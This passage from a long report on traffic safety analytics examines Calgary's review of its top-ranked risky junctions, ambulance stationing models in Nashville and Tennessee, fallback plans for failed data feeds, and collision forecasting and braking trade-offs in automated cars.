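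City staff reviewed the 50 junctions with the highest scores, and the City of Calgary's *Top 50 Highest-Risk Locations Reviewed* (2026) gives the result for each one. They proposed treatments for 26 junctions, at a total cost of C$6,045,000. They set aside 15 because of recent or planned works and six because of errors in the collision data. The other three need more study or coordination.

| Proposed treatment | Junctions | Total cost | Expected reduction in pedestrian crash risk |
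|---|---|---|---|
| Curb extensions, medians or similar changes | 11 | $1,405,000 | 30–45% |
| Flashing beacons | 3 | $450,000 | 30–40% |
| Flashing beacons with curb extensions | 2 | $340,000 | 70–80% |
| Raised crossings | 2 | $400,000 | 30–50% |
| Roundabouts | 4 | $1,550,000 | About 30% (all crashes) |
| Traffic signals | 4 | $1,900,000 | 50–70% |

Curb extensions widen the sidewalk at a crossing, so people have less road to cross and drivers can see them sooner. The beacons flash when a pedestrian presses a button.

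The estimate that beacons and curb extensions together prevent 70 to 80 percent of crashes looks too high. If beacons alone prevent at most 40 percent of crashes, and curb extensions prevent at most 45 percent of the remainder, the two together prevent at most 67 percent. They could reach the estimated range only if each made the other more effective, and the city gives no evidence for that.

The city's list also doesn't give the expected number of crashes at each junction, which is needed to work out how many crashes a treatment would prevent. One signal costs $475,000, about the same as one beacon at each of five junctions. If all the junctions were equally dangerous, the five beacons would prevent roughly three times as many crashes as the signal. The signal would be the better choice only at a junction much more dangerous than those five, and a score out of 100 doesn't show how much more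 dangerous one junction is than another.

Calgary's treatments are subject to funding approval, and council was still amending the draft budget on 6 December 2026, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Calgary council keeps office conversion funding in draft budget* (2026). If council approves the money, the city could design the highest-risk projects in 2027 and build them in 2028 and 2029.

### What the review caught

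Without the review, the city might have spent money on 24 junctions that didn't need a new project or weren't ready for one. At six of the 15 junctions with recent or planned works, the city had already changed the road, so the model may have scored a layout that no longer existed. Two of those six had new bike projects that altered the junction's shape. At most of the other nine, works were planned or under way.

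The overlap also mildly supports the model's ranking, because the city had separately decided to add curb extensions or beacons at several of the top-ranked junctions. But the model may have influenced some of those decisions. A motion on the tracking site CivicCheck YYC refers to a 2025 city report on the platform, so staff may have had earlier results.

The six junctions with data errors are more worrying. The city doesn't describe the errors, but if one placed a crash at the wrong junction, another junction has one crash too few and may rank too low. Six out of 50 is probably not typical of the whole network, since errors that raise a score push junctions into the top 50. The reviewers wouldn't see errors that lower a score.

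A reviewer can also wrongly clear a site. The junction of 16th Avenue and 12th Street SW ranked fourth, but staff set it aside because the city had recently improved it. In the summer of 2026, a driver hit Marc Pritchard there as he crossed on a mobility scooter. Pritchard was unhurt and told CTV News that the junction still worried people, partly because traffic stops in only two directions and there is a park next to it. A recent improvement doesn't prove that a junction is safe, although one minor crash is too little evidence to conclude that the improvements failed.

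### Why the review could not find misses

Calgary's staff reviewed the top 50 junctions, 0.3 percent of those the model had scored. They could remove false positives from the top of the list, but they could not have found a dangerous junction ranked 5,000th. The 50th junction scored 93.55, and another 87 that they did not review scored above 90.

Suppose 170 of the 17,000 junctions need work, and the model ranks 40 of them in its top 50. Reviewers would confirm 80 percent of the list, and the model would look excellent. But it would have found only 40 of the 170, a recall of 24 percent, which reviewers could not discover by checking the list alone.

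Checking a random sample of the other junctions would help only a little. The remaining 130 dangerous junctions would be spread among 16,950, so a sample of 200 would contain one or two of them on average. A city would do better to check low-ranked junctions with other signs of danger, drawn from ambulance records, residents' complaints or road crews' experience. FHWA recommends consulting maintenance staff during network screening because they spend so much time driving on local roads.

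Calgary limited its risk ranking to junctions without signals, so the ranking can't identify dangerous junctions with signals or dangerous crossing points between junctions. According to The Sprawl, most pedestrian and cyclist deaths in the city happen on arterial roads and on collectors, the busy roads within neighbourhoods. Many junctions on arterial roads have signals, so the city needs a separate way to find the dangerous ones.

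### What a miss costs

If a model misses a junction that has a pedestrian crash every two years, about five people will be hit there over the next decade. By Calgary's estimates, curb extensions costing perhaps $160,000 would prevent about two of those crashes.

GHSA's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), from the association of American state highway safety offices, puts the economic cost of US pedestrian deaths in 2024 at US$94 billion. That is about US$13 million per death, more than twice the price of Calgary's whole package of road works.

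A risk ranking is most likely to miss danger where records are sparsest. Calgary doesn't track near misses because they are hard to detect and verify, according to LiveWire Calgary's *Calgary traffic safety questions arise after two weekend pedestrian deaths* (2026). The city argues that most pedestrian collisions cause injuries, so its approach captures the vast majority of serious incidents. That holds only if police learn of the injuries. In the Swedish comparison described earlier, police had recorded only 59 percent of the pedestrians injured by vehicles.

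A junction can also have few crashes because it frightens people away, even if the risk to each person who uses it is high. In Montgomery County's function for night-time crashes, going from 10 pedestrians a day to 100 raises the predicted crashes by 190 percent, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises them by another 110 percent. A junction with 1,000 pedestrians a day therefore has about six times the predicted crashes of an otherwise similar one with 10, but 100 times the people, so the predicted risk to each person is about 16 times higher at the quiet junction.

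The true ratio is probably smaller, because the county estimated most of its pedestrian numbers, and errors in those estimates make crashes appear to depend less on how many people walk. Even so, a ranking by expected crashes will put the busy junction first. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent the most crashes with a fixed budget. But a street too dangerous to walk along may never reach the top of the ranking, and its residents may have to drive or stay at home.

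### Residents' reports and minimum standards

Residents know about some of these places, and CTV News reports that Calgary used complaints to 311, its non-emergency service line, alongside the model. Raj Dhaliwal, a councillor whose ward had six of the city's 13 highest-scoring junctions, told a committee that many newcomers there have no car and walk to transit stops, often in the dark. Dhaliwal had been telling officials for two years that people in the ward travel differently.

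The drawback of relying on complaints is that some people complain much more than others. The City of Edmonton reports that when it asked residents of one neighbourhood to mark traffic dangers on an online map, it mailed 4,543 notices and 42 people placed 111 pins. A city that spent its money wherever it received the most complaints would favour people with the time and confidence to complain. Montgomery Planning presents its analysis partly as a remedy for this "squeaky wheel" problem.

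A city can avoid much of that bias by sending an engineer to check a junction after one credible report, instead of counting complaints. The engineer would go even if the model had ranked the junction low. If 170 junctions a year needed a one-day check, the work would occupy one engineer for most of a year. Reports help only if the city acts on them. The Calgary writer Kirti Bhadresa filed many 311 reports about a street in Capitol Hill, and the city took about a decade to cut the speed limit there by 10 kilometres per hour.

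Minimum standards protect people even where neither the model nor residents have identified a danger. A city could require a safe crossing near every school and bus stop, or a pavement on every busy street. Some highway agencies already apply standards like these. New Hampshire puts centre-line rumble strips on undivided highways with a speed limit of at least 40 miles per hour and a wide enough road surface in good condition, whatever their crash record. Standards could make a large difference for pedestrians, since three in five American pedestrian deaths happen in places without a pavement, according to GHSA. A pavement would not have prevented all of these deaths, because some happened on freeways.

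The main objection is cost. One of Calgary's funding options is $20 million a year for about 300 locations, or roughly $67,000 each. At that rate, treating all 17,000 junctions would cost $1.1 billion and take 57 years.

Spending on standards also leaves less for the most dangerous places. The $6 million for Calgary's 26 junctions would pay to treat about 90 ordinary ones at $67,000 each. If treatments cut crashes by the same percentage everywhere, treating the 26 prevents more crashes only if they are at least three and a half times as dangerous as the ordinary ones. They probably are if the model is reasonably accurate, because they come from the top 0.3 percent of the list. This advantage shrinks for junctions further down the list, and at some point a cheap standard for every district prevents more crashes than another expensive project.

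Standards cost least when a city applies them before it builds a street. Anthony El-araj, Calgary's traffic services manager, told councillors that the city was spending money "retrofitting streets recently built". Lower speed limits are also relatively cheap, and Calgary is cutting the limit from 50 to 40 km/h on 350 kilometres of streets. A sensible plan would probably spend most of the construction budget on the ranked sites and use low speeds and basic crossings to limit harm at dangerous places that the ranking misses.

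### Assessing a junction that nobody has built

Once a city has chosen a site, it may have to choose between several designs. None of them has been built, so there are no crash records or footage of near misses to compare. A safety performance function estimates the average number of crashes for that type of junction, but it gives the same estimate for two designs that differ only in features it doesn't include.

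Engineers can instead run a microsimulation, in which software moves each vehicle individually through the design. They count conflicts as a surrogate measure for crashes. The usual software moves vehicles by simple rules that researchers devised to reproduce traffic flow. The simulated drivers keep safe distances, so they rarely get into the kinds of conflicts that human drivers do.

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested whether crash frequency could be predicted better by simulating drivers with a model learned from real traffic. They simulated the morning peak at five junctions with traffic signals in Leeds, England, using a standard rule-based driver model and a machine-learning model from the company Inverted AI, trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19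 countries. With each model, they simulated an hour at each junction five times and recorded the shortest time to collision in every conflict.

To get from conflicts to crashes, they used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating the chance of events more extreme than any on record. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Here the extreme event is a time to collision of zero, which means a crash. The researchers took the closest conflicts, fitted a curve to how quickly they became rarer as the time to collision shrank, and extended the curve to zero. The chance that one of these conflicts is a crash is:

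R = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the cut-off for a close conflict in seconds, σ (sigma) describes how widely the conflicts spread below the cut-off, and ξ (xi) describes the shape of the curve's tail. With u = 1, σ = 0.25 and ξ = −0.2, R is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.00032, which is about one crash per 3,000 close conflicts. If σ is 0.22 instead, R is about 50 times smaller, so a slight change in the simulated conflicts can greatly change the forecast.

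Using the machine-learning model's conflicts, all five forecasts fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals for the recorded crash rates when the researchers fitted a curve to each simulated hour and averaged the results. Only three did when they pooled the five hours before fitting. One junction's forecast fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, although the simulated traffic was the same. The rule-based model's forecasts were either zero or statistically invalid. Earlier researchers had made that model work by tuning it to traffic filmed at the junction, which is impossible for a design that has not been built.

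The forecasts fell within all five intervals, but this is limited evidence of their accuracy. The intervals are wide because the junctions had only 17 recorded crashes between them in three years, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five. A guess of one a year would have had a smaller average error (0.53 crashes) than either the separate fits (0.61) or the pooled ones (0.56). The forecasts did correctly identify the most dangerous junction, which no constant guess could do.

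The conversion to annual crashes is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues multiplied by all 8,760 hours in a year, as if every hour were the morning peak. Their published formula leaves out the number of close conflicts. If they used it for the forecasts, a junction with 50 close conflicts an hour would get the same forecast as one with five, provided the conflicts were equally severe. The number of conflicts should be one of the main factors when a city compares two designs.

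The machine-learning model also produced some crashes in simulation, and counting them directly gave the worst forecasts of all. Three junctions had none. One had a single crash in five simulated hours, equivalent to 1,752 a year, and another had 27, equivalent to 47,304 a year. The real figure for that last junction was 2.67. Liu and colleagues think this happened because the training data had many near misses but hardly any crashes, so the model learned how people get into and out of conflicts, but not how they fail to get out of them.

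The study covered only crashes between vehicles at existing junctions. A more useful test would simulate the old and new layouts of junctions that a city has already rebuilt, then compare the predicted change in crashes with the actual change.

Cities are already trying such tools. The FIA, the governing body of world motorsport, and the company Roadscor have developed one that runs thousands of simulations of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians at a junction. *FIA’s road safety simulation tool takes spotlight at Smart City Expo* (Browning, 2026) reports that a 2025 pilot in Rome identified 374 potential conflict scenarios at a busy junction and 111 in the proposed redesign. The 70 percent drop is in simulated conflicts, and nobody yet knows how many crashes the redesign would prevent. The simulations also showed that parts of the new design could put pedestrians at greater risk, so the city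 could revise the crossings and signal timings before building them.

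## Emergency response: from a forecast to where crews wait

Ambulance services can use crash forecasts to decide where crews should wait over the next few hours. If a crew is in the wrong place when a call comes in, it can take several minutes longer to arrive.

Four tasks determine how soon help arrives: forecasting how many incidents each area will have, detecting incidents that have happened, deciding where free crews wait between calls (stationing), and deciding which crew goes to a call (dispatch). A crash-risk model does the forecasting and is mainly used for stationing.

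Better detection can save time without any forecast. The US Department of Transportation reports that variable speed-limit signs linked to an AI system in Tennessee responded to crashes an average of nine minutes before anyone reported them to the traffic management centre. The system's warnings were correct 88 percent of the time, with a false warning rate of 1.6 percent. These figures come from live operation. Nine minutes is far more than the average time saved by any of the stationing methods below. But the signs warn drivers and do not send ambulances, and a witness may phone for an ambulance well before the traffic centre hears of the crash.

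Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *On Algorithmic Decision Procedures in Emergency Response Systems*, use forecasts only between incidents, to decide where crews wait. When a call comes in, their method always sends the nearest free crew. They reject holding that crew back from a minor call because a model expects a serious one nearby. First responders told them that a dispatcher typically picks a crew in 5 to 10 seconds and can hardly judge from a call how severe an incident is. Using forecasts only between incidents also limits the harm from a bad one, which can leave a crew in the wrong place but cannot delay its departure. Software that also chose the crew would carry more risk, and EU law has specific rules for it.

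### Choosing where crews wait

Planners often treat stationing as a p-median problem, where p is the number of crews. They look for the p waiting places that make the average distance or travel time to an incident as short as possible. In symbols, they minimise:

total = sum over areas i and sites j of aᵢ × dᵢⱼ × Yᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the forecast number of incidents in area i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance or travel time from site j to that area. Yᵢⱼ is 1 if the nearest crew to area i waits at site j, and 0 otherwise. Each area must have exactly one nearest crew, and the plan must use exactly p sites.

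A hypothetical county has one crew and two districts. District A has 40 percent of the calls and district B has 60 percent. The crew takes 4 minutes to reach a call in the district where it is waiting and 12 minutes to reach one in the other. The average response time is 8.8 minutes if the crew waits in A (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 12) and 7.2 minutes if it waits in B (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12), so it should wait in B.

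As with ranking junctions, only the relative sizes of the forecasts matter here. If a model overstated the calls in district A alone by more than half, the crew would wait in the wrong district.

With more crews, the number of possible plans grows quickly. There are about 30 million ways to choose 20 waiting places from 30. Planners therefore often use a shortcut called the greedy-add method, which puts the first crew in the best single place, then adds each further crew wherever it helps most. The result may not be the best plan overall. In a town spread along a straight road, the method puts the first crew in the middle and leaves it there when a second is added, but the best plan for two crews is to have one wait a quarter of the way in from each end.

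The p-median formula also assumes that the nearest crew is always free. *Collaborative Research Project to Coordinate the Data from the CRASH Predictive Analytics* (Baroud, Dubey and colleagues, 2021) allows for busy crews by multiplying each site's part of the total by the share of all forecast incidents it covers, raised to a power α. If α is 0, this is the ordinary p-median problem. If α is 1, a kilometre driven from a site that covers half of all incidents counts five times as much as one driven from a site that covers a tenth. The program then places extra crews near busy areas, but if α is too high, quiet areas end up far from any crew.

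### Moving crews during the day in Nashville

A plan for where crews wait may be good at noon but poor ten minutes later, when three crews have left for a crash downtown. Pettet and colleagues (2020) tested whether moving the remaining crews would help. They simulated Nashville's 26 ambulance crews on a grid of 900 one-mile squares, trained a forecasting model on 35,858 crashes from 2018, and tested the plans on 2,728 crashes from January 2019.

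Their main method uses simulation to decide where free ambulances should wait. Every hour in the standard version, the program considers each depot a free ambulance could move to. It uses the forecasting model to generate five possible sequences of crashes for the next two hours, then simulates the response to each, always sending the nearest free crew. Moves score better if they lead to shorter response times and less driving. The program cannot try every combination of moves, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the moves that have scored best so far. It plans for each ambulance separately, assuming the others stay where they are. A central program then compares the results and makes sure no depot gets more ambulances than it can hold.

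The researchers also tested a simpler method, which moved crews every half hour according to each area's past average crash rate. With its best settings, the mean response time fell and response times varied less, but the median hardly changed, so the gain went mainly to callers who would have waited longest. The tree search also improved on leaving crews at fixed depots, but it could perform badly with poor settings. The study gives no overall percentage improvement for either method.

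The researchers also tested the tree search with perfect forecasts of the coming crashes. Response times fell well below those of the simpler method, but each crew drove two to four miles at every hourly move, which would add 48 to 96 miles a day for an ambulance on duty around the clock. With the better versions of the simpler method, crews drove less than a mile per move.

A later study, *Hierarchical Planning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Smart and Connected Communities* (Pettet, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2021), reported the gains in seconds. It divided Nashville into five to seven regions. One program decided how many crews each region should have, and another decided where in the region they should wait. The table compares this method with leaving the crews at fixed depots.

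| Simulated conditions | Average time saved per call |
|---|---|
| Steady crash rates | 7.5 seconds |
| Local surges in crashes | 21.6 seconds |
| Local surges, with realistic travel times | About 23 seconds |
| Three ambulances out of service | About 82 seconds |

When crash rates were steady, the upper quartile of response times (the wait that a quarter of callers exceed) fell by about 71 seconds. The average fell by only 7.5 seconds, so some callers who would have had a quick response probably waited longer. This may be a good tradeoff, but a service should be aware of it.

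The 7.5-second gain also assumes that the forecast average crash rates are exactly right, because the researchers generated the test crashes from the same rates that the planning program used. However, the fixed crews also started from a plan based on expected crash rates, so the table measures the benefit of moving crews during the day, not the whole benefit of forecasting.

Real ambulances are also much busier than the simulated ones in the 2020 study, which responded only to crashes. January's 2,728 crashes come to 88 a day. At 20 minutes each, the figure used in the 2021 study, they would occupy 26 crews for about 5 percent of the time. Real crews also attend heart attacks, falls and other emergencies, so fewer are free to move. Moving the free ones might matter more as a result, but we can't tell how much more from the 2020 study.

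### Tennessee's 19 percent

The US Department of Transportation's *Crash Prediction Model for Tennessee Showed Response Time Savings* (2025) reports an average improvement in response time of 19 percent with 20 roadside-assistance trucks, and up to 8 percent across several fleet sizes. The tool it describes forecasts crashes for four-hour periods and blocks of 42 square miles.

That description seems to combine two different tools. The Tennessee Highway Patrol has used a map divided into six-by-seven-mile blocks since late 2013. The 19 percent comes from research by Baroud and colleagues, who made forecasts for individual interstate segments. They also used four-hour periods, because first responders told them that crews are most often redeployed every four hours.

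The researchers had records of about 78,000 crashes from 2017 to 2020 and about 5,000 road segments. They trained several models on traffic, weather, road layout and recent crashes, and tested them on later months. The best neural networks had a precision of about 19 percent and a recall of about 33 percent. But the researchers had removed segments with few or no crashes, which accounted for 23 percent of all crashes. If the networks never flag those segments, their recall across all crashes is about 25 percent.

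The researchers then simulated a year of crashes and sent the nearest free truck to each one. They compared the learned models with a forecast based on historical crash rates, modelled on the one that Tennessee's responders used. They used the distance that the simulated trucks drove as a guide to response time, and did not time any real trucks.

The 19 percent appears to come from a comparison with α set to 1. At that setting, the average distance with 20 trucks fell from 21.4 to 17.4 kilometres. But the historical forecast did better with α set to 0, when its average was 19.3 kilometres. The following table uses the best setting for each forecast:

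| Trucks | Historical forecast | Best learned model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.1 km | 40.1 km | 5% |
| 15 | 25.5 km | 22.5 km | 12% |
| 20 | 19.3 km | 16.2 km | 16% |

The same neural network did best at all three fleet sizes. The reported average of up to 8 percent is lower than expected from these figures, perhaps because it includes less favourable settings.

Tennessee had only 10 trucks at the time, according to an earlier paper from the same project, *Learning Incident Prediction Models Over Large Geographical Areas for Emergency Response Systems* (Vazirizade, El Said and colleagues, 2021). The most relevant gain is therefore 5 percent, or about two kilometres per crash. Going from 10 to 15 trucks would have helped far more, cutting the average distance by about 40 percent even with the historical forecast, though trucks and drivers cost much more than software.

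The federal summary also reports that the average number of crashes for which no truck was free fell by up to 75 percent. That figure can only come from the simulations with 20 trucks, where such crashes were already rare, at about 0.01 per four-hour period. With 10 trucks, the average fell from 0.51 to 0.46 at the best settings.

Better recall did not always lead to better stationing. One logistic regression model flagged 32 percent of the crashes, compared with 4 percent for the historical forecast, and its precision was also higher. Yet with 10 trucks, its plans led to slightly longer drives, 42.8 kilometres against 42.1. A likely reason is that the historical forecast more closely matched the actual distribution of crashes across the network, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.63 for the regression. To station trucks well, a model has to predict each area's share of the crashes accurately,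 even if it cannot predict which segment will have one.

Leakage may also have inflated the results. Traffic congestion was one of the inputs, and the researchers found the crash rate was almost seven times the average when heavy rain and congestion occurred together. If the congestion readings came from the same four hours as the crashes, the crashes caused some of that congestion.

### Results from services in use

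The Highway Patrol's map provides weak evidence from real operations. The tool cost $263,000 to set up and about $125,000 a year to run, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Troopers Use Big Data to Predict Crash Sites* (2017). It combines crash reports with weather, special events and traffic citations. Troopers can see the map in their cars and patrol the marked areas when they have time.

The patrol's average response time to crashes fell from 37 minutes in 2012 to 25 minutes in 2016, according to Route Fifty's *Troopers use ‘big data’ to predict crash sites* (2017). This improvement is much larger than any in the simulations, which is a reason to doubt that the map caused all of it. The period also begins more than a year before the launch, and there is no comparison with similar areas where troopers did not use the map. Staffing, call handling or the mix of crashes could have changed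 too. WKNO's *Tennessee Sheriffs Will Receive Technology That Can Help Predict Fatal Crashes* (2017) notes that improvements cannot be attributed directly to the program, though a patrol spokesperson was confident it had played a role.

Minnesota uses crash forecasts to plan patrols and is considering using them for blood supplies. Its Crash Foresight Tool scores more than 7,300 road segments by the likelihood of a fatal or serious-injury crash, according to *MnDOT Risk-Based Traffic Safety Predictive Analysis* by HDR, the consultancy that developed the tool with the state transport department. The strongest predictors include segment length and past crashes involving speeding, impaired driving, unbelted occupants, and young or old drivers. A long segment may therefore score highly just because it contains more road, so a commander deciding where to park one patrol car would also need the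 risk per mile.

The State Patrol has built the tool into its patrol planning. HDR's example is a stretch of US Highway 10, where fatal and serious-injury crashes fell from an average of 4.5 a year between 2019 and 2024 to none in 2025, while police enforced speed limits more heavily. If the true rate had stayed at 4.5, a year without such crashes would have about a 1 percent chance. But the patrol chose places that looked dangerous, so some regression to the mean is likely. HDR also chose this example from a statewide programme. The result is encouraging, but it needs a comparison with similar roads that got no extra enforcement.

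Emergency organisations in Minnesota are also evaluating high-risk places for storing whole blood, which crews can give to patients who are bleeding heavily. A long-term ranking suits this decision better than an hourly forecast, because planners would not move a blood refrigerator every few hours. The ranking also covers serious crashes, which are more likely than minor ones to cause heavy bleeding. But planners would need to combine it with the distance to hospital, because stored blood may save more lives near a quieter road an hour from a trauma centre than near a dangerous road five minutes from one. HDR has not yet reported results from this work.

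The State Patrol is also one of 14 agencies piloting a separate platform around St. Cloud, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *St. Cloud Area Law Enforcement Testing Data Analytics Tool*. The platform uses predictive algorithms and historical crash data to help agencies decide where to patrol first. In any such programme, patrols can change the data that later models learn from.

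### When the forecast misses a district

Suppose half the calls in district B are missing from the data used to train the county's model. Of every 100 real calls, 40 come from A and 60 from B, but the data contain 40 from A and only 30 from B. The model therefore predicts more calls in A, and the crew waits there. The average response time rises from 7.2 to 8.8 minutes, and callers in B wait 12 minutes instead of 4.

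A simulation that used the same data would support the wrong decision. Over the 70 recorded calls, the average wait is 7.4 minutes if the crew waits in A and 8.6 if it waits in B. The simulation would show a 13 percent improvement, while real callers would wait 22 percent longer. The Tennessee simulation and the 2020 Nashville study both used crash records from the state transport department, so missing crashes could have affected their results in the same way.

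The error matters only if it changes where the crew waits. If a quarter of B's calls were missing, the data would still contain 45 from B and 40 from A, so the crew would wait in the right place. If more than a third of B's calls were missing, the crew would wait at A instead. The Swedish and Scottish comparisons showed that under-reporting on that scale is common in police records.

An ambulance service could make up for calls missing from police records by training the model on its own log of the calls it answers. It could also compare real response times with the simulated ones. In this county, an average of 8.8 minutes instead of the simulated 7.4 would soon reveal a problem.

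The number of deaths such delays cause is uncertain. Vazirizade and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Sánchez-Mangas and colleagues as finding that responding ten minutes sooner can cut road deaths by 33 percent. If each minute has the same proportional effect, saving one minute would prevent about 4 percent of deaths, and the 23 seconds saved in the Nashville simulation would prevent about 1.5 percent. In the two-district county, a caller in B would be about 38 percent more likely to die after a 12-minute wait than after a 4-minute one. Deaths across the county would rise by about 7 percent if crashes in both districts were equally severe.

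These are rough estimates. The effect of a minute's delay probably depends on the injury, since a person with severe bleeding may die within minutes while someone with a broken wrist can wait. Comparisons of fast and slow responses can also mislead, because remote roads tend to have both slower ambulances and faster traffic. The estimate should not be applied to Tennessee's roadside-assistance trucks, because they can protect a crash scene and clear the road but do not replace an ambulance. The Tennessee researchers nevertheless cite it to show why their results matter.

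### Minimum cover and spare vehicles

The most direct protection against a missed district is a rule that every area must have a crew within a set time, whatever the forecast. If Xⱼ is 1 when a crew waits at site j and 0 otherwise, the rule for each area i is:

sum of Xⱼ over all sites within T minutes of area i ≥ 1

The forecast aᵢ does not appear in this rule, so no error in the forecast can weaken it.

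The planning program in the 2021 Nashville study first gives each region a minimum number of crews, enough to keep up with its expected incidents, then assigns the rest wherever they would reduce waiting most. But a region with many unrecorded incidents would get too low a minimum. Pettet and colleagues warn that some regions may get no crews if there are too few overall.

A service can then use the forecast only to place its spare crews. If the two-district county had three crews, it could keep one in each district and place the third where the forecast is higher. If a bad forecast put the third crew in A, callers in B would still get help within 4 minutes unless B's own crew was already out. When B's crew leaves, the spare crew should move to B to restore the minimum, even if the model predicts more calls in A.

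This protection costs money. A county with only one crew cannot offer both districts a 4-minute response, however accurate its forecast, so it needs a second crew or an agreement with a neighbouring service. Even where there are enough crews, holding some in quiet districts may slightly raise the average response time. The people accountable for the service have to decide how much extra waiting in busy districts they will accept to avoid very long waits elsewhere.

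### Overrides and failed data feeds

Dispatchers need to be able to refuse a recommended move. They may know that a bridge has closed, a crew is at the end of a long shift, or a festival has drawn thousands to a normally quiet park. The planning program in the 2021 study also took an average of three minutes per decision, during which an ambulance due to be moved might have left on a call. The study's design places a human operator between the program and the dispatch system.

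Dispatchers should be able to refuse the model's suggestions quickly, and the service should log each refusal so that managers can later check whether the dispatcher's decision or the model's suggestion was better. If dispatchers refuse nearly every suggestion, the service is paying for a forecast it does not use, as happened with the crash predictions in Missouri's I-270 pilot.

The service also needs a plan for when the forecast fails. A complete failure is easy to notice, but a feed can also keep running with wrong data. Baroud and colleagues found that the times in their crash records had suddenly switched from a 24-hour to a 12-hour format without "a.m." or "p.m.". A program written for the old format would read 5 p.m. as 5 a.m. A service that relied on a model trained on these records could station too few crews near busy roads during the evening rush hour. A daily count of crashes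 by hour would have revealed the problem, because afternoon and evening crashes would have disappeared.

When a feed stops or fails such a check, crews can return to their fixed stations, and dispatchers can keep sending the nearest free crew. In the Nashville simulations, crews at fixed stations took an average of only 7.5 to 23 seconds longer per call in normal operation than crews placed using the forecast. Because the delay is so small, a service should switch the forecast off as soon as it seriously doubts the data.

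The decision is harder in a disaster. In simulation, moving crews helped most when three ambulances were out of service, but a storm that disables ambulances may also cut the communications that the planning program needs. The 2020 Nashville design partly addresses this by letting each ambulance's own computer plan that ambulance's moves, with little exchange of data. Every crew should also have a printed list of fallback stations in case the network fails.

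## Automated driving: predicting a collision seconds ahead

An automated car two seconds away from a pedestrian has no fallback if its forecast fails, unlike an ambulance crew, which can drive back to its usual station.

### From sensors to brakes

An automated car predicts collisions from what its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect at that moment, so it does not depend on police crash records. Software estimates the type, position and speed of each nearby road user and tracks them from one moment to the next. It then forecasts where each could go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. It estimates the chance that one of those paths will cross the car's own, and chooses whether to continue, slow down or brake.

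Nadarajan, Botsch and Sardina (2018), in *Machine Learning Architectures for the Estimation of Predicted Occupancy Grids in Road Traffic*, describe one way to calculate that chance. They divide the road ahead into small cells and estimate, for each future moment, the probability that something will occupy each cell:

P(occupied) = min(1, sum over all road users and their possible paths of z × p)

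Here p is the probability of a path, and z is 1 if the path covers the cell at that moment and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a cyclist ahead has a 70 percent chance of riding straight on, a 25 percent chance of turning across the car's lane and a 5 percent chance of stopping. Only the turn would put the cyclist in a particular cell two seconds from now, so the cell has a 25 percent chance of being occupied. If a pedestrian also has a 10 percent chance of being there, the formula gives 35 percent. If the two move independently, the exact figure is 32.5 percent. The formula's figure is slightly higher, and so more cautious, because adding the two chances double-counts the case where both are in the cell.

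The car can compare several routes and speeds against these cells and choose a low-risk combination. It has to forecast further ahead when it is moving faster. A car with speed v and a maximum deceleration of a must start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before it would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 7 m/s², that is 0.8 seconds at 25 miles per hour and 2 seconds at 62. A pedestrian can change direction in two seconds, so the car sometimes has to brake before anyone could be sure that it needs to.

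### A missed pedestrian or a needless stop

Braking at the first hint of danger would save some pedestrians but cause more rear-end crashes. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the driver behind can avoid a crash only if the time gap between the cars is at least as long as that driver's reaction time. If a car makes a needless emergency stop from 50 km/h, a driver following one second behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the stopped car at about 35 km/h.

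Hitting a pedestrian at that speed is usually much worse than hitting a car, because seat belts and a metal shell protect the car's occupants. The formula used earlier for patrols therefore implies that an automated car should brake even when a collision with a pedestrian is fairly unlikely. But few of the pedestrians it passes are at risk of being hit, and it reassesses each one many times a second, so even a small false-alarm rate can cause many needless stops.

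*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) measured missed collisions and needless braking in simulation. Its braking system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a braking car ahead. In a second set of trials with road users entering the car's path, it missed 24.2 percent of the avoidable collisions and braked needlessly in 1.12 percent of the harmless trials. At that rate, a car with 100 similar harmless encounters a day would make about one needless emergency stop daily, though ordinary encounters may be easier to judge than the simulated ones.

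The researchers accepted that many misses because they designed the system as a last-resort backup to a main driving system, which should handle most crossings first. Accepting them is reasonable if the two systems fail independently. But if glare or heavy rain affects both, the backup will tend to miss the same pedestrians the main system misses.

A car can also reduce false alarms by waiting for a danger signal to persist. *LSRE* (2025) tested this on 30 minutes of normal driving in a simulator. Its model wrongly signalled danger in 8.29 percent of video frames, or about two and a half minutes. A filter that stopped the signal from flickering on and off cut this to 0.98 percent, or about 18 seconds. However, waiting delays the car's response, and at 50 km/h a car travels almost 7 metres in half a second.

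### Why a low average error can hide danger

Researchers often score path forecasts by the average distance between the predicted and actual positions. This measure can favour a dangerous model. Suppose 100 pedestrians stand at the kerb, and over the next two seconds 95 wait and five walk 2.8 metres into the road. One model gives every pedestrian a 99.9 percent chance of waiting. Its average error is only 0.14 metres, because it is almost exactly right about the 95 who wait and wrong by 2.8 metres about the other five.

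A second model gives each pedestrian a 95 percent chance of waiting and a 5 percent chance of stepping out, which is perfectly calibrated. Averaging its possible positions for each pedestrian into a single point gives an error of 0.27 metres, almost twice the first model's. Yet the first model understates the danger fiftyfold, and a car relying on it would pass all 100 pedestrians at full speed.

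A score that uses the probabilities themselves would favour the better model. One such score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better. The overconfident model scores 0.35 and the calibrated one 0.20, because −ln(p) is large when a model gives a probability of 0.1 percent to something that then happens.

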